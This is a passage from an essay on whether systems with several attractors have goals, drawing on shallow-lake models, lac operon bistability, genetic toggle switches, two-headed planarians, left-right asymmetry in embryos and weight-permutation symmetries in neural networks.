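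Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) raised a similar challenge for lakes in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a*. They simulated lakes with and without alternative equilibria and found three tests that could distinguish the two. They then applied the tests to 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the northeastern United States, measuring murkiness by chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. The real lakes resembled the simulated ones without alternative equilibria. Chlorophyll averaged over more than three years rose steadily with nutrients. This is strong evidence against two attractors as the general explanation of murky lakes, though a few bistable lakes could go unnoticed in a sample that size.

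In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) combined 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects on natural communities and rarely detected a threshold. But when they put thresholds into simulated data, a little random variation was enough to hide them. So their result is better evidence that managers can't rely on finding a threshold than that thresholds don't exist.

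The two-state model is still in use. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, published two years after the study of 902 lakes, starts from the observation that lakes can change suddenly from healthy to unhealthy. Some ecosystems probably have several attractors, but many that appear to may have only one, which responds steeply to outside conditions. A lake of this second kind has a single, different attractor at each level of pollution, so there are never two to choose between.

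### Whether an ecosystem has a goal

When a lake has two attractors, one reason to identify its goal by resilience rather than basin volume is that persistence under disturbance is a mark of goal-directed behavior. But the result can depend on which kind of resilience we use. In the lake model with no inflow, the clear state has the higher engineering resilience (speed of return), while the murky state has the higher ecological resilience (size of shock absorbed). If we use speed of return, raising the inflow from 0.02 to 0.03 changes the lake's goal from clear to murky, even though both attractors remain and a clear lake stays clear.

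Lake managers don't choose their aims by resilience, and may want to restore a murky lake even if it is very resilient. Walker and colleagues note that resilience is "not always a good thing", that people sometimes have to overcome it, and that different groups can disagree about which basin is desirable.

In economic models of lakes, the preference for one state over another comes from an explicit score. *Optimal management and spatial patterns in a distributed shallow lake model* (2015) scores each moment by ln k − γP², where k is the phosphate that farmers let into the lake, P is the phosphorus in the water and γ is the weight given to clean water. Farmers gain from a high k, and everyone who wants a healthy lake gains from a low P. The weight γ appears in the score but not in the equation for the lake, so two communities with different values of γ could want different things from identical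 lakes. Even with a fixed score, there can be a starting level of phosphorus, called a Skiba point, from which two plans are equally good, one leading to a clear lake and the other to a murky one, as *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* explains.

This suggests that ecosystems have no goals of their own, only states that people prefer. Walker and colleagues hold something close to this view, describing the combined systems of people and nature that they study as organizing themselves "without intent". The people in such a system have intentions, but the system as a whole doesn't, any more than a market does.

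Other ecologists have described ecosystems as developing toward a particular state. Frederic Clements, in *Plant Succession* (1916), compared a plant community to an organism that develops toward a mature form, the climax. Eugene Odum wrote in *The Strategy of Ecosystem Development* (1969) that ecosystems develop in an orderly way toward a stable state that is well protected from disturbance. *A Cognitive Model of an Epistemic Community* combined the views of lake scientists into a single model of shallow lakes. The model settled in the murky state unless something kept disturbing it. The researchers suggested that most shallow lakes may naturally tend to become murky, but also that the result might reflect the scientists they had asked, who specialized in managing and restoring lakes that were already rich in nutrients.

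It is hard to argue that a system with two attractors has a single natural direction, since a murky lake that returns to being murky after a disturbance is as orderly as a clear lake that returns to being clear. Calling the murky state a malfunction, like a disease, requires a standard of health. Natural selection can supply one for an animal, because its ancestors survived and reproduced with the help of organs that worked in a certain way, but a lake has no such ancestry. The good of the lake's inhabitants doesn't easily supply a standard either, because clear water suits rooted plants and murky water suits algae. Even on Bedau's view, which requires that a goal have value for something, it is unclear whose good would count.

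Persistence is the most promising candidate for a goal of the whole system. Holling cites a comparison of evolution to a game in which "the only payoff is to stay in the game", and Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* identifies Holling's 1973 article as the source of the use of resilience as a norm that critical systems should strive for. Persistence fits the budworm forest well because the outbreaks help the fir, spruce and birch to go on living together. If the forest's goal were to keep budworm rare, it would have failed in every outbreak.

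This is a disjunctive goal, because the forest can meet it with many budworms or with few. The forest could still fail to meet it by losing one of its tree species for good. In the lake model, the corresponding goal is "clear or murky". Every starting state except the threshold leads to one or the other, so no spill or cleanup could make the lake miss this goal. The lake has a goal here only in the weak sense that the marble in the bowl has one, and it gives no reason to prefer clear water.

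## Hysteresis: when the end state depends on the past

In the lake model, a murky lake stays murky after phosphorus stops flowing in, while a lake that was clear all along stays clear. Both lakes follow the same equation with the same inflow, so the difference must come from their pasts. This dependence of the present state on past conditions is called hysteresis, and it means that undoing a change may not undo its effect. If such a system has a goal, we may not be able to identify it just from how the system works now.

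### The loop

The two-dip system has hysteresis if we add a push h that we can vary:

x' = x − x³ + h

Suppose h starts at −1, where the only attractor is at −1.32. We raise h to +1, slowly enough for the ball to keep up with its attractor, and then lower h again.

| h | Ball's position while h rises | Ball's position while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | +0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | +1 |
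| +0.3 | −0.79 | +1.13 |
| +1 | +1.32 | +1.32 |

As h rises, the ball stays in the left-hand dip until h reaches about +0.385. There the dip merges with the hump and disappears, and the ball rolls from −0.577 to 1.155. As h falls, the ball stays in the right-hand dip until h reaches about −0.385, and then rolls from 0.577 to −1.155. A graph of position against h has separate upward and downward paths, which form a loop. The ball jumps where the slope of the rule, 1 − 3x², is zero, because an attractor loses its stability there.

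Between the two thresholds, the ball can rest in either state under the same conditions. Once it has jumped to the right, returning h to 0 won't bring it back, and we have to lower h below −0.385.

A temporary change in h can also have a lasting effect if it is long enough. With the ball at −1 and h at 0, we can raise h to 1 and then return it to 0. If this pulse lasts 1.3 units of time, the ball doesn't quite reach the top of the hump and rolls back to −1. If the pulse lasts 1.4 units, the ball passes the top and ends at +1.

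A system with one attractor can trace a loop too, if conditions change faster than it can settle. Under the rule x' = h − x, x follows h with a delay, so at any given h it is lower while h is rising than while h is falling. But if we stop changing h and wait, x ends up at the same value either way. In the two-dip system with h between the thresholds, the two values stay apart however long we wait. An experiment to detect hysteresis therefore has to run long enough to rule out a delay.

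### Bacteria that stay switched on

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk. The genes it needs for this are grouped in the lac operon. One of them produces permease, a protein that carries lactose into the cell. A repressor protein keeps the genes off by binding to the DNA, until a molecule called an inducer disables it. Experimenters often use TMG, an artificial inducer similar to lactose that the cell can't digest. Permease brings TMG into the cell, where it disables the repressor, and the cell then makes more permease. A cell whose lac genes are already on therefore tends to keep them on.

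Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner described this switch in 1957. They found that a culture that seemed partly switched on could be a mixture of fully induced and uninduced cells, as *Tunable recombinant protein expression in E. coli* recounts. They also identified a "maintenance" concentration of inducer. *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* (Gordon, Halliday and colleagues, 2009) explains that at this concentration, cells that already have permease take in enough TMG to stay on, while cells without it stay off.

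Cohn and Horibata showed two years later how long the difference can last. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (Narang and Pilyugin, 2007) describes the experiment. Cells that received TMG and glucose together made almost none of the lactose-digesting enzyme, but cells that received TMG 15 minutes before the glucose went on making it for up to 130 generations. Over 130 doublings, growth dilutes a cell's original contents by a factor of about 10³⁹, so none of the original permease could have remained in a typical descendant, and the cells must have kept making more. Mutants without working permease didn't show the effect.

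Ozbudak, Thattai and colleagues (2004), in *Multistability in the lactose utilization network of Escherichia coli*, measured both thresholds. They gave the bacteria a gene for a green fluorescent protein that switches on along with the lac genes. They prepared one batch of cells fully on and another fully off, and grew samples of each for 20 hours at various levels of TMG. Cells that were initially off switched on only above 30 micromolar, while cells that were initially on switched off only below 3 micromolar. Between those levels, a cell's final state depended on which batch it came from, although near the thresholds growing numbers of cells switched by chance. The cells that were on glowed more than a hundred times as brightly as those that were off, and no cell glowed at an intermediate level. An average over the whole culture would have hidden this gap, because the average rises smoothly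 as more cells switch on.

The loop disappeared when Ozbudak and colleagues weakened the repressor's effect. In normal cells, the repressor can reduce the activity of the lac genes 170-fold. They added extra copies of the DNA site that the repressor binds to, which left less repressor for the genes. The cells still had two thresholds when the repressor could reduce activity 50-fold. When it could reduce activity only 5-fold, each cell's brightness rose smoothly with the level of TMG, whatever the cell's history. In their mathematical model, the loop vanishes below a 9-fold reduction.

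All of these experiments used TMG, and the evidence for two attractors is weaker when the bacteria feed on lactose. Narang and Pilyugin attribute this to the dilution of permease as a cell grows. In TMG, the cell lives on some other food, so its growth rate doesn't depend on permease, and the loss to dilution is proportional to the amount of permease present. In lactose, more permease also means faster growth, so the loss is proportional to the square of the amount. A cell with a lot of permease then loses it so fast that two stable levels are, by their calculation, virtually impossible. Adding glucose makes two attractors possible again, because the cell can then grow without relying on permease. Experiments with lactose and glucose together have given conflicting results.

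*Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* (2020), a single-cell study, found that when lactose arrives, cells with at least one molecule of the digesting enzyme respond readily, while cells with none have to wait for a random burst of gene activity, sometimes for several divisions. All the cells eventually switch on, so this is a delay and not hysteresis, but someone who looked at the culture too early could confuse the two because both can produce a mixture of on and off cells.

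The difference between TMG and lactose matters for any claim about the cell's goal. The lac genes help the bacterium feed on lactose. In TMG, a cell that is on uses resources to make enzymes for a sugar it can't digest, yet it returns to this state after small disturbances. If every attractor is a goal in the thin sense, the on state in TMG is a goal. It would hardly qualify on a view like Bedau's, which ties goals to what is good for something.

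### A switch built to have two states

Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, built a bistable system on purpose. They gave bacteria two genes, each of which produces a repressor that turns the other gene off. If u and v are the amounts of the two repressors, their model of the switch is

u' = α₁/(1 + v^β) − u

v' = α₂/(1 + u^γ) − v

The fraction in each equation is the rate at which the cell makes one repressor. This rate falls as the other repressor builds up. The constants α₁ and α₂ are the rates without repression, and the exponents β and γ describe how steeply repression increases. The last term is loss through breakdown and dilution.

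Suppose that α₁ and α₂ are both 2.5 and both exponents are 2. If u = 2 and v = 0.5, the cell makes the u repressor at the rate 2.5/(1 + 0.25) = 2 and the v repressor at the rate 2.5/(1 + 4) = 0.5. Each repressor is lost at the same rate as it is made, so this is a fixed point, and so is its mirror image, u = 0.5 and v = 2. Both are attractors. A small extra amount of u suppresses v, and with less v the cell makes more u, so whichever repressor starts ahead gets further ahead until losses balance production. A third fixed point, where u and v are both about 1.11, is unstable. It lies on the line u = v, which is the boundary between the basins. *Balancing a genetic toggle switch by real-time feedback control and periodic forcing* cites evidence that cells that start with neither repressor go to one attractor or the other by chance.

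Mutual repression alone doesn't guarantee more than one resting state. If both exponents are 1 and α₁ and α₂ both equal α, the conditions for a fixed point are u + uv = α and v + uv = α, so u must equal v and the switch has only one resting state. Gardner and colleagues conclude that at least one exponent must be greater than 1 and that the production rates of the two repressors must be reasonably well balanced.

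They built six versions, and five of them were bistable. In one test, they grew the cells for six hours with IPTG, a chemical that disables one of the repressors, and then washed it out. Five hours later, the five bistable versions were still in the "high" state, in which the cells glow green, while ordinary inducible genes had returned to the low state. Heat, or a different chemical for some versions, then switched them to the low state, where they stayed after the researchers removed it. In a longer test, cells of one version stayed in their starting state, high or low, for 22 hours without any inducer.

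At about 40 micromolar IPTG, in the version they studied most, the low attractor disappears, leaving only the high one. When the researchers wash the IPTG out, the low attractor comes back, but by then the cells are in the high attractor's basin. As with the pulse of h, the exposure has to last long enough. Cells began to switch after three to four hours of IPTG and finished after about six. Switching took this long because growth had to dilute the disabled repressor. Heat destroys the other repressor directly, so it switched cells back in 35 minutes or less.

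### Worms with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If someone cuts off the head and tail of an ordinary planarian, the trunk grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Neighboring cells in the worm exchange electrically charged particles through channels called gap junctions. *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration* (2010), by Oviedo and colleagues, reported that after these channels were temporarily disrupted, pieces of worm grew a head at each end, and did so again in later rounds of regeneration without further treatment.

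In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) followed up with nearly 600 *Dugesia japonica* trunks. They soaked the trunks for two to three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, then moved them to plain water. Three weeks after the first cut, they sorted the worms and cut many of them again, this time without octanol. The drug leaves the worms' tissues within about a day, so it can't have affected the second round directly.

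| Worms cut | Regrew in | Two-headed | Normal-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worms | Octanol, then water | 25% | 72% |
| Two-headed worms | Water | 100% of 100 | None |
| Normal-looking treated worms | Water | 23% of 155 | 77% of 155 |

Surprisingly, the drug had also affected the normal-looking worms in the last row. They had the usual tissues, distribution of stem cells and activity in the genes that mark head and tail, but when Durant and colleagues cut them again, nearly a quarter grew two heads. The researchers call such worms cryptic. Using a dye that responds to voltage, they found that the electrical pattern across a cryptic worm differs from that of an untreated one, although the dye reveals only the outermost cell layers.

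Anatomy therefore doesn't fully describe a worm's state, just as angle doesn't fully describe a pendulum's. An untreated worm and a cryptic worm can look identical but later develop differently.

The results also suggest that the cryptic condition is less permanent than the two-headed one. No two-headed worm returned to normal when cut in water, but about 23 percent of the cryptic worms became two-headed after a single cut. If that rate held for every cut, about 27 percent of cryptic worms would still look normal after five cuts. A cryptic worm that nobody cuts keeps its single head, so whether its condition counts as an attractor depends on whether we include cutting among the disturbances.

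Durant and colleagues found that cutting two-headed worms and soaking them in SCH-28080, a drug that changes the voltage in the opposite direction, could restore normal anatomy in later regeneration. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, the same drug can leave pieces of ordinary *D. japonica* with no head.

*The role of early bioelectric signals in the regeneration of planarian anterior/posterior polarity*, a later paper from Durant's group, found that altering the voltage during only the first three hours after the cut was enough to produce two heads. It describes the processes that set up head and tail as mutual repressors. If that is right, each end of the worm may contain something like the toggle switch, and a brief electrical change may determine which state that switch settles into.

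### Has the worm's target changed?

Michael Levin, whose laboratory did much of this work, interprets the two-headed worms as having a new target. Durant and colleagues define a "target morphology" as the anatomy that stops growth and remodeling once the animal has reached it. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin compares it to a thermostat's setpoint and describes cases where an experience changes the setpoint but not the "standard hardware". For example, a wound to a deer's antler can lead the deer to grow an extra branch at the same place in later years, after it has shed the injured antler. On this interpretation, the genes supply the hardware, and the electrical pattern stores the shape that the worm will rebuild.

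This way of thinking gave researchers a reason to cut the normal-looking worms again instead of dismissing them as treatment failures. It also suggested that changing the electrical pattern could restore the normal shape without changing the genes, and the experiments with SCH-28080 supported this.

But "target" may add little beyond the claim that the worm has more than one attractor. Durant and colleagues define the target as wherever growth stops, so saying that a treated worm has a new target just means that it now settles somewhere else, as does a ball pushed over the hump. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, built a computer model that uses molecular and physiological processes to account for the head and tail patterns produced by a wide range of treatments. A good causal model weakens the argument that we need goals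 to explain the results, though it doesn't prove that goal language is false, since a thermostat has such a model too.

Another explanation is that, after octanol, local tissue near both ends of the trunk may carry signals that promote heads. Each end could then regrow its head after amputation without a stored plan of the whole body. The return of the second head doesn't by itself distinguish this explanation from a stored plan. A whole-body voltage pattern fits Levin's interpretation better, but such a pattern could also consist of local states that influence one another.

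Cryptic worms are the hardest case for the idea of a rewritten target. They stop growing when they have one head, so by the definition above their target is the normal body. If it had become a two-headed body, they should have kept growing or remodeling. Yet cutting them produces two heads about a quarter of the time. A single setpoint, like a thermostat's temperature, can't describe this mix of outcomes, because "one head three times out of four" isn't a shape that a body can reach. *Bistability of Somatic Pattern Memories* (Pezzulo et al., 2021) interprets the varied outcomes differently, based on models of how brains store and retrieve memories. In this interpretation, the target is more like a stored set of alternatives, with one selected at random at each cut.

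### What the present rules leave open

With the lac switch, an on cell and an off cell can sit side by side in 10 micromolar TMG. They have the same genes and surroundings, and each returns to its own state after a small disturbance. If a system's goal is the single end state it returns to, the two cells have different goals even though they follow the same rules. On that definition, a system's present rules alone don't determine its goal.

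A weaker version of the view holds if we add the present state. The rule of motion uses only the present state, so the past can affect the future only through what it has left behind, in this case permease. Two cells with the same rules, conditions and amount of every molecule would have the same prospects, whatever their histories. When two systems seem to differ only in their pasts, as an untreated worm and a cryptic worm do, the observer has probably left out a variable.

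One could try to give a system a new goal by pushing its state into another basin, or by changing the basins themselves, as raising h to 1 and holding it there does. What Flint calls retargeting fits a change of basins better, because it requires a new target set. Pushing a bistable system from one attractor to the other leaves the target set as it was.

Gordon and colleagues measured both kinds of change in the same bacteria. When cells began in the off state in 6 micromolar TMG, about 0.3 percent switched on by chance. Deleting two genes that help the cell copy its DNA into RNA accurately made this 55 times as common, since a copying error can leave a cell briefly short of working repressor. Mutations that switched the lac genes on permanently were about a thousand times rarer than chance switching in normal cells, at roughly three cells in a million. Both kinds of cell glow green and pass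 the on state to their descendants. If someone removed the TMG, the cell that switched by chance would turn off again, while the mutant would stay on because its mutation changed the basins themselves instead of just pushing the cell from one basin into the other.

But the line between state and rules depends on how long we watch. Over a few days, a cell's DNA is part of its rules. In a model of evolution over thousands of generations, the DNA sequence is a slowly changing part of the state, and a mutation is a push to that state. A neural network's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, but they are its state during training, when the order of the examples can affect where they settle.

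The room whose thermostat can be set to 18 or 22 degrees illustrates the ambiguity. If we treat the dial as an external condition, the room has only one attractor, and turning the dial changes it. Now suppose the dial has notches at the two settings, so that it slips back to 18 if left at 19 and on to 22 if left at 21. If we count the dial as part of the state, the room and dial together have two attractors, with a boundary at a dial position of 20, and the same turn pushes the system from one basin to the other. Heating the room to 30 degrees changes neither the dial nor the temperature to which the room returns.

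Flint's example of a robot moving a vase works the same way. Altering a few memory registers counts as retargeting if the registers belong to the rules. If they belong to the state, the robot and vase form a system with many attractors, one for each destination the registers can hold, and the alteration is a push. Levin describes the worm's genes as the machine and the voltage pattern as the dial. Someone who counts voltage as part of the worm's state can instead describe octanol as moving the worm between basins that its genes already made available. Both descriptions predict the same number of heads, so counting heads alone can't distinguish them.

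### The occupied basin and the whole repertoire

One response to hysteresis is to define a system's goal at any moment as the attractor of the basin it occupies. This occupied-basin criterion applies the conditional reading to one system at one time. It gives the on cell and the off cell different goals and predicts what each will do after a small disturbance. Unlike basin volume, it doesn't require us to choose a reference distribution.

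Alternatively, a system's goal could be the full set of attractors it has under present conditions. Both cells then have the same goal, whatever their histories. On this criterion, present rules alone still determine a system's goal, as long as the rules include external conditions such as the level of TMG.

The occupied-basin criterion makes failure hard to describe, because a shock that switches a cell off only replaces one goal with another, as overwriting the guess did in the square-root program. Under this criterion, a system's goal can also change when almost nothing in the system has. If a researcher gives toggle cells in the low state enough IPTG, the low attractor vanishes and the cells' goal becomes "high" at once, hours before they switch. If the researcher washes the IPTG out after two hours, the cells' goal goes back to "low". These changes of goal only restate where the cells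 would end up, which weakens a defender's reply that a person's aims also change with circumstances.

The repertoire criterion is too coarse for individual cells, because it gives an on cell and an off cell the same goal even though only one keeps making permease. It works better for a population. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* describes how a group of genetically identical cells can benefit from having members in different states, because some may survive a disaster that kills the rest. This is better than responding to new conditions, the paper adds, only when the cells can't respond in time. If natural selection has favored a switch for that reason, the trait it favored may be having both states available.

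A repertoire can also be hard to list. Different treatments can make pieces of *D. japonica* grow one head, two heads or none. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes worms of another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, that grew heads shaped like those of three other planarian species after a brief octanol treatment. Unlike the two-headed worms, these worms remodeled their heads to the usual shape within several weeks. The temporary shapes were therefore stages on the way to an attractor and don't belong in the repertoire, though someone who examined the worms only in the first week or two would have included them.

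A list of end states doesn't fully describe what the toggle switch is for. Gardner and colleagues proposed it as a memory unit for cells, which has to hold whichever state someone last put it in. They wanted it to "stay high if set high, and stay low if set low", which includes both end states and the starting states that should lead to each. The attractor the toggle now occupies doesn't describe that goal, and neither does "high or low". A faulty toggle that flipped at random every few hours would spend nearly all its time in one of those two states, but it would be useless as a memory.

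## Symmetry: when different end states count as the same

A toggle switch works as a memory only because its two states differ. In many other systems with two attractors, the difference seems to matter little. If a heavy weight buckles an upright beam, the result is a buckled beam whether it bends left or right. If the two bends are one outcome, we don't have to choose which one is the goal. The usual reason for treating them as one is that the rules governing the beam are symmetric between left and right.

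### Symmetries and orbits

A symmetry of a system is a transformation of its states that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the system runs. The beam's rule of motion is x' = rx − x³, where x is the sideways bend and r is the load. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of both terms, so two beams that start as mirror images remain mirror images.

The mirror image of an attractor is therefore also an attractor. If r = 1 and every state near +1 moves to +1, then every state near −1 moves to −1, and the two basins are mirror images. The same reasoning applies to any symmetry, so the attractors of a symmetric system come in families. Mathematicians call such a family a group orbit, the set of all states that the system's symmetries produce from one state.

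To count the members of a state's orbit, we divide the number of symmetries by the number that leave the state unchanged. The beam has two symmetries, the mirror reflection and the trivial one that does nothing. Both leave a straight beam unchanged, so its orbit has 2/2 = 1 member. Only the trivial one leaves a bent beam unchanged, so its orbit has 2/1 = 2 members.

Two independent copies of the two-dip equation, x' = x − x³ and y' = y − y³, have eight symmetries, because we can choose separately whether to flip the sign of x, whether to flip the sign of y, and whether to exchange x and y.

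| Fixed point | Symmetries that leave it unchanged | Size of its orbit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), an attractor | 2 (do nothing, exchange x and y) | 8/2 = 4 |
| (1, 0), unstable | 2 (do nothing, flip y) | 8/2 = 4 |
| (0, 0), unstable | 8 | 8/8 = 1 |

The three orbits account for all nine fixed points, and the four attractors form one orbit. In other systems the attractors form several orbits. The ring of 83 oscillators has 41 attractors, and reversing its direction turns a state with q twists into one with −q, so the attractors form 20 pairs plus the in-phase state, or 21 orbits. Symmetry is therefore a reason to count a left twist and a right twist as the same outcome, but not one twist and two twists.

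### Turning two attractors into one

If we treat all the members of each orbit as a single state, we get a simpler system called a quotient. For the beam, we can ignore the direction of the bend and keep only its squared size, s = x². The rule of motion then becomes

s' = 2xx' = 2s(r − s)

With r = 1, s has an unstable rest point at 0 and an attractor at 1. This single attractor replaces the two at −1 and +1, and its basin contains every s above 0. A push from +1 to −0.2 sends the beam to the other side, but s only drops from 1 to 0.04. It then returns to 1, so the beam has recovered if we describe it by s alone.

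This works because the rule for s doesn't contain x. If we add a steady sideways push h, the rule for s gains the term 2hx, whose sign depends on which way the beam is bent. We could then no longer predict how s would change from s alone.

If we count the beam's end states as the same, it has one goal, but this argument depends on three premises. The rules must be exactly symmetric, the difference between the end states must not matter to anything relevant, and we must have been able to describe them as the same before knowing where the system settles.

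### A tiny bias

Real beams are never perfectly symmetric. With h = 0.001 and r = 1, the attractors are at 1.0005 and −0.9995, and 50.03 percent of starting points drawn uniformly from −2 to 2 lead to the right-hand one. The bias is negligible by these measures.

However, a beam usually starts out straight, before any weight is added. If r rises slowly from −1 to 1, the beam leans slightly to the right from the beginning. The left-hand attractor doesn't exist until r reaches about 0.019, and by then the beam is already at 0.16 on the right, so it buckles to the right every time. If the beam also shakes enough to overcome the bias as it begins to buckle, it goes left almost as often as right. An asymmetry that barely changes the basins can therefore decide every outcome, depending on how the system reaches its end state.

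### Embryos without a left-right cue

An early mouse embryo looks much the same on both sides, yet its heart and other organs develop in a consistent left-right arrangement. In a small pit called the node, hairlike cilia rotate and drive fluid to the left, and the gene *Nodal* then becomes active on that side. If the flow acts like the bias h, removing the flow should produce normal and mirror-image animals in equal numbers.

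The classic findings fit this prediction. According to *Half a century of handedness research*, half of the mice with two copies of the *iv* mutation have mirror-image organs, and so do half of people with primary ciliary dyskinesia, a disease of the cilia. But Ochandorena-Saa, Perthame and colleagues (2026), in *Wnt and Nodal asymmetries stratify mouse laterality phenotypes*, found a different split in mice with a mutation in *Ccdc40*, which cilia need in order to beat. Although these mice had no detectable flow, 70 percent developed normally, 15 percent were complete mirror images, and 15 percent had heterotaxy, in which the organs don't match one another.

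Proportions vary in other mutants too, as shown by counts in *Tbx5 Buffers Inherent Left/Right Asymmetry Ensuring Symmetric Forelimb Formation*, *PIERCE1 is critical for specification of left-right asymmetry in mice* and *ciBAR1 loss in mice causes laterality defects*.

| Mutated gene | What the researchers recorded | Normal | Reversed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ccdc40* | Organ placement around birth | 70% | 15% | 15% mixed |
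| *inv* | Organ placement in embryos | 21 of 30 | 9 of 30 | None |
| *ciBAR1* | Direction in which the embryo turns | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | None |
| *Pierce1* | Side where the gene *Pitx2* is active | 6 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 6 on both sides, 2 on neither |

Some of these samples are small, and the mutations don't all affect the cue in the same way. Still, the *Ccdc40* result is hard to reconcile with exact symmetry, since normal mice outnumbered mirror-image ones by more than four to one. A little flow may have remained, and other researchers have proposed that two working cilia are enough. But Ochandorena-Saa and colleagues found variable patterns of *Nodal* activity that didn't match any measurable difference in flow. They conclude that the flow only biases the direction of an asymmetry that some other mechanism produces.

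A more basic reason to doubt the symmetry is that molecules themselves have a handedness. According to *Left-right symmetry breaking in mice by left-right dynein*, biologists usually trace the first left-right difference to this handedness. An exact mirror image of a normal mouse would consist of mirror-image molecules, but a mouse with reversed organs has ordinary ones. The embryo's rules are therefore at best approximately symmetric, and the first premise fails if we apply it strictly.

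The second premise is better supported. People whose organs are completely reversed usually have no symptoms, whereas heterotaxy often comes with complex heart defects, which every *Ccdc40* mouse with heterotaxy had. If we ascribe a goal to the embryo, "all organs in matching positions" seems more accurate than "heart on the left", because it includes the normal arrangement and its mirror image but excludes heterotaxy. Mixed arrangements also have mirror images, and the heart had looped to the right in half of the mice with heterotaxy and to the left in the other half. So the outcomes fall roughly into two families, one matched and one mixed.

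### Driving on the left or the right

Driving conventions have a similar structure. Suppose p is the share of drivers who keep right, and drivers gradually adopt whichever side leads to fewer head-on meetings. A simple rule for this is

p' = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The attractors are p = 0 and p = 1, and the boundary between them is p = 1/2. Exchanging left and right replaces p with 1 − p, which is an exact symmetry of the rule. Either convention keeps drivers out of each other's way, so "everyone on the same side" is a plausible single goal.

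The symmetry applies only if everyone changes sides together. Two countries joined by a bridge have four possible arrangements: both left, both right, and two in which they differ. Swapping left and right everywhere turns "both left" into "both right" and each mismatched arrangement into the other, but never a matched arrangement into a mismatched one. When one country chooses alone, the side can matter because its neighbor's convention acts as a bias. Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, when its neighbors already drove on the right.

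The difference between two end states can matter even when the symmetry is exact. In the toggle switch model with equal constants, exchanging the two repressors also exchanges the two attractors, yet the switch's memory depends on which attractor it is in.

### Symmetries made to order

The third premise is necessary because a contrived transformation can satisfy the definition of a symmetry. In the tilted system x' = x − x³ + 0.2, the attractors are at 1.088 and −0.879, and no reflection of the line both fits the rule and exchanges them. We can construct a different transformation by releasing one ball at 0 and another at −0.5, and pairing the positions they occupy at each moment. If we also trace both paths backward in time, the pairs cover everything between the two attractors except the boundary, which we pair with itself. We pair the positions beyond the attractors in the same way, using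 a ball arriving from far away on each side. Swapping every position with its partner fits the rule of motion by construction and exchanges the two attractors.

One remedy is to require the transformation to be smooth. Close to an attractor, a smooth symmetry only rescales small displacements, so it preserves the rate of return. The rates here are 2.55 and 1.32, so no smooth symmetry can exchange the two attractors. The contrived symmetry isn't smooth, because it is infinitely steep at the upper attractor. The same test separates the clear lake from the murky one, because their rates are 0.40 and 0.24 respectively when no phosphorus flows in.

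Another remedy is to list the allowed transformations before finding the attractors. Obvious candidates include swaps of identical parts and changes of sign, which exchange the two square roots and turn a stored pattern in some memory networks into its negative. On the billiard table, if we ignore the colors of the balls, any two can trade places, but no such swap or reflection of the table turns a tight cluster into an even spread. The resting arrangements therefore don't form one orbit, so symmetry doesn't justify treating "at rest somewhere" as a single outcome.

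### Billions of copies of one neural network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. A simple network with n hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ) + s

Exchanging two units only reorders the sum, so the output stays the same. The S-shaped function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of one unit's w, b and a therefore also leaves the output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Ten units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, which gives 3,715,891,200 weight settings that compute the same function. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* is an early study of these transformations as a group.

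A network of this kind is irreducible if every unit responds to the input and affects the output, and no unit duplicates another up to sign. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results by Sussmann and others to show that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if they lie in the same orbit. It also shows that only the trivial symmetry leaves an irreducible network's weights unchanged, so its orbit has the full n! × 2ⁿ members. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) extends the first result to networks with several hidden layers, under certain conditions.

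If two of the ten units are exact duplicates, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, so the orbit shrinks to about 1.86 billion settings. But infinitely many other settings compute the same function, because the duplicates can divide their combined output weight in any proportion.

For the 3.7 billion settings, all three premises hold. The network's design fixes the symmetries before training begins, and all the settings give the same output for any given input, so the differences don't matter to anyone who uses the network. Training is also symmetric under reordering. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random starting weights favor no order, and that training from reordered weights gives the reordered result. So there is no reason to call one of these settings the goal of training and the others failures.

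### Linking networks from separate training runs

Separate training runs start from different random weights, so they rarely produce identical networks. To compare two trained networks, researchers often average their weights in varying proportions and measure each mixture's loss. The barrier between the two networks is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds what we would expect from their individual losses.

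Even networks that differ only in the order of their units can have a high barrier between them. Suppose one network computes tanh(5x) − tanh(x), and a second lists the same two units in the opposite order. Halfway between them, both units have input weight 3 and output weight 0, so the network outputs zero for every input. Reordering the second network's units to match the first's removes the barrier.

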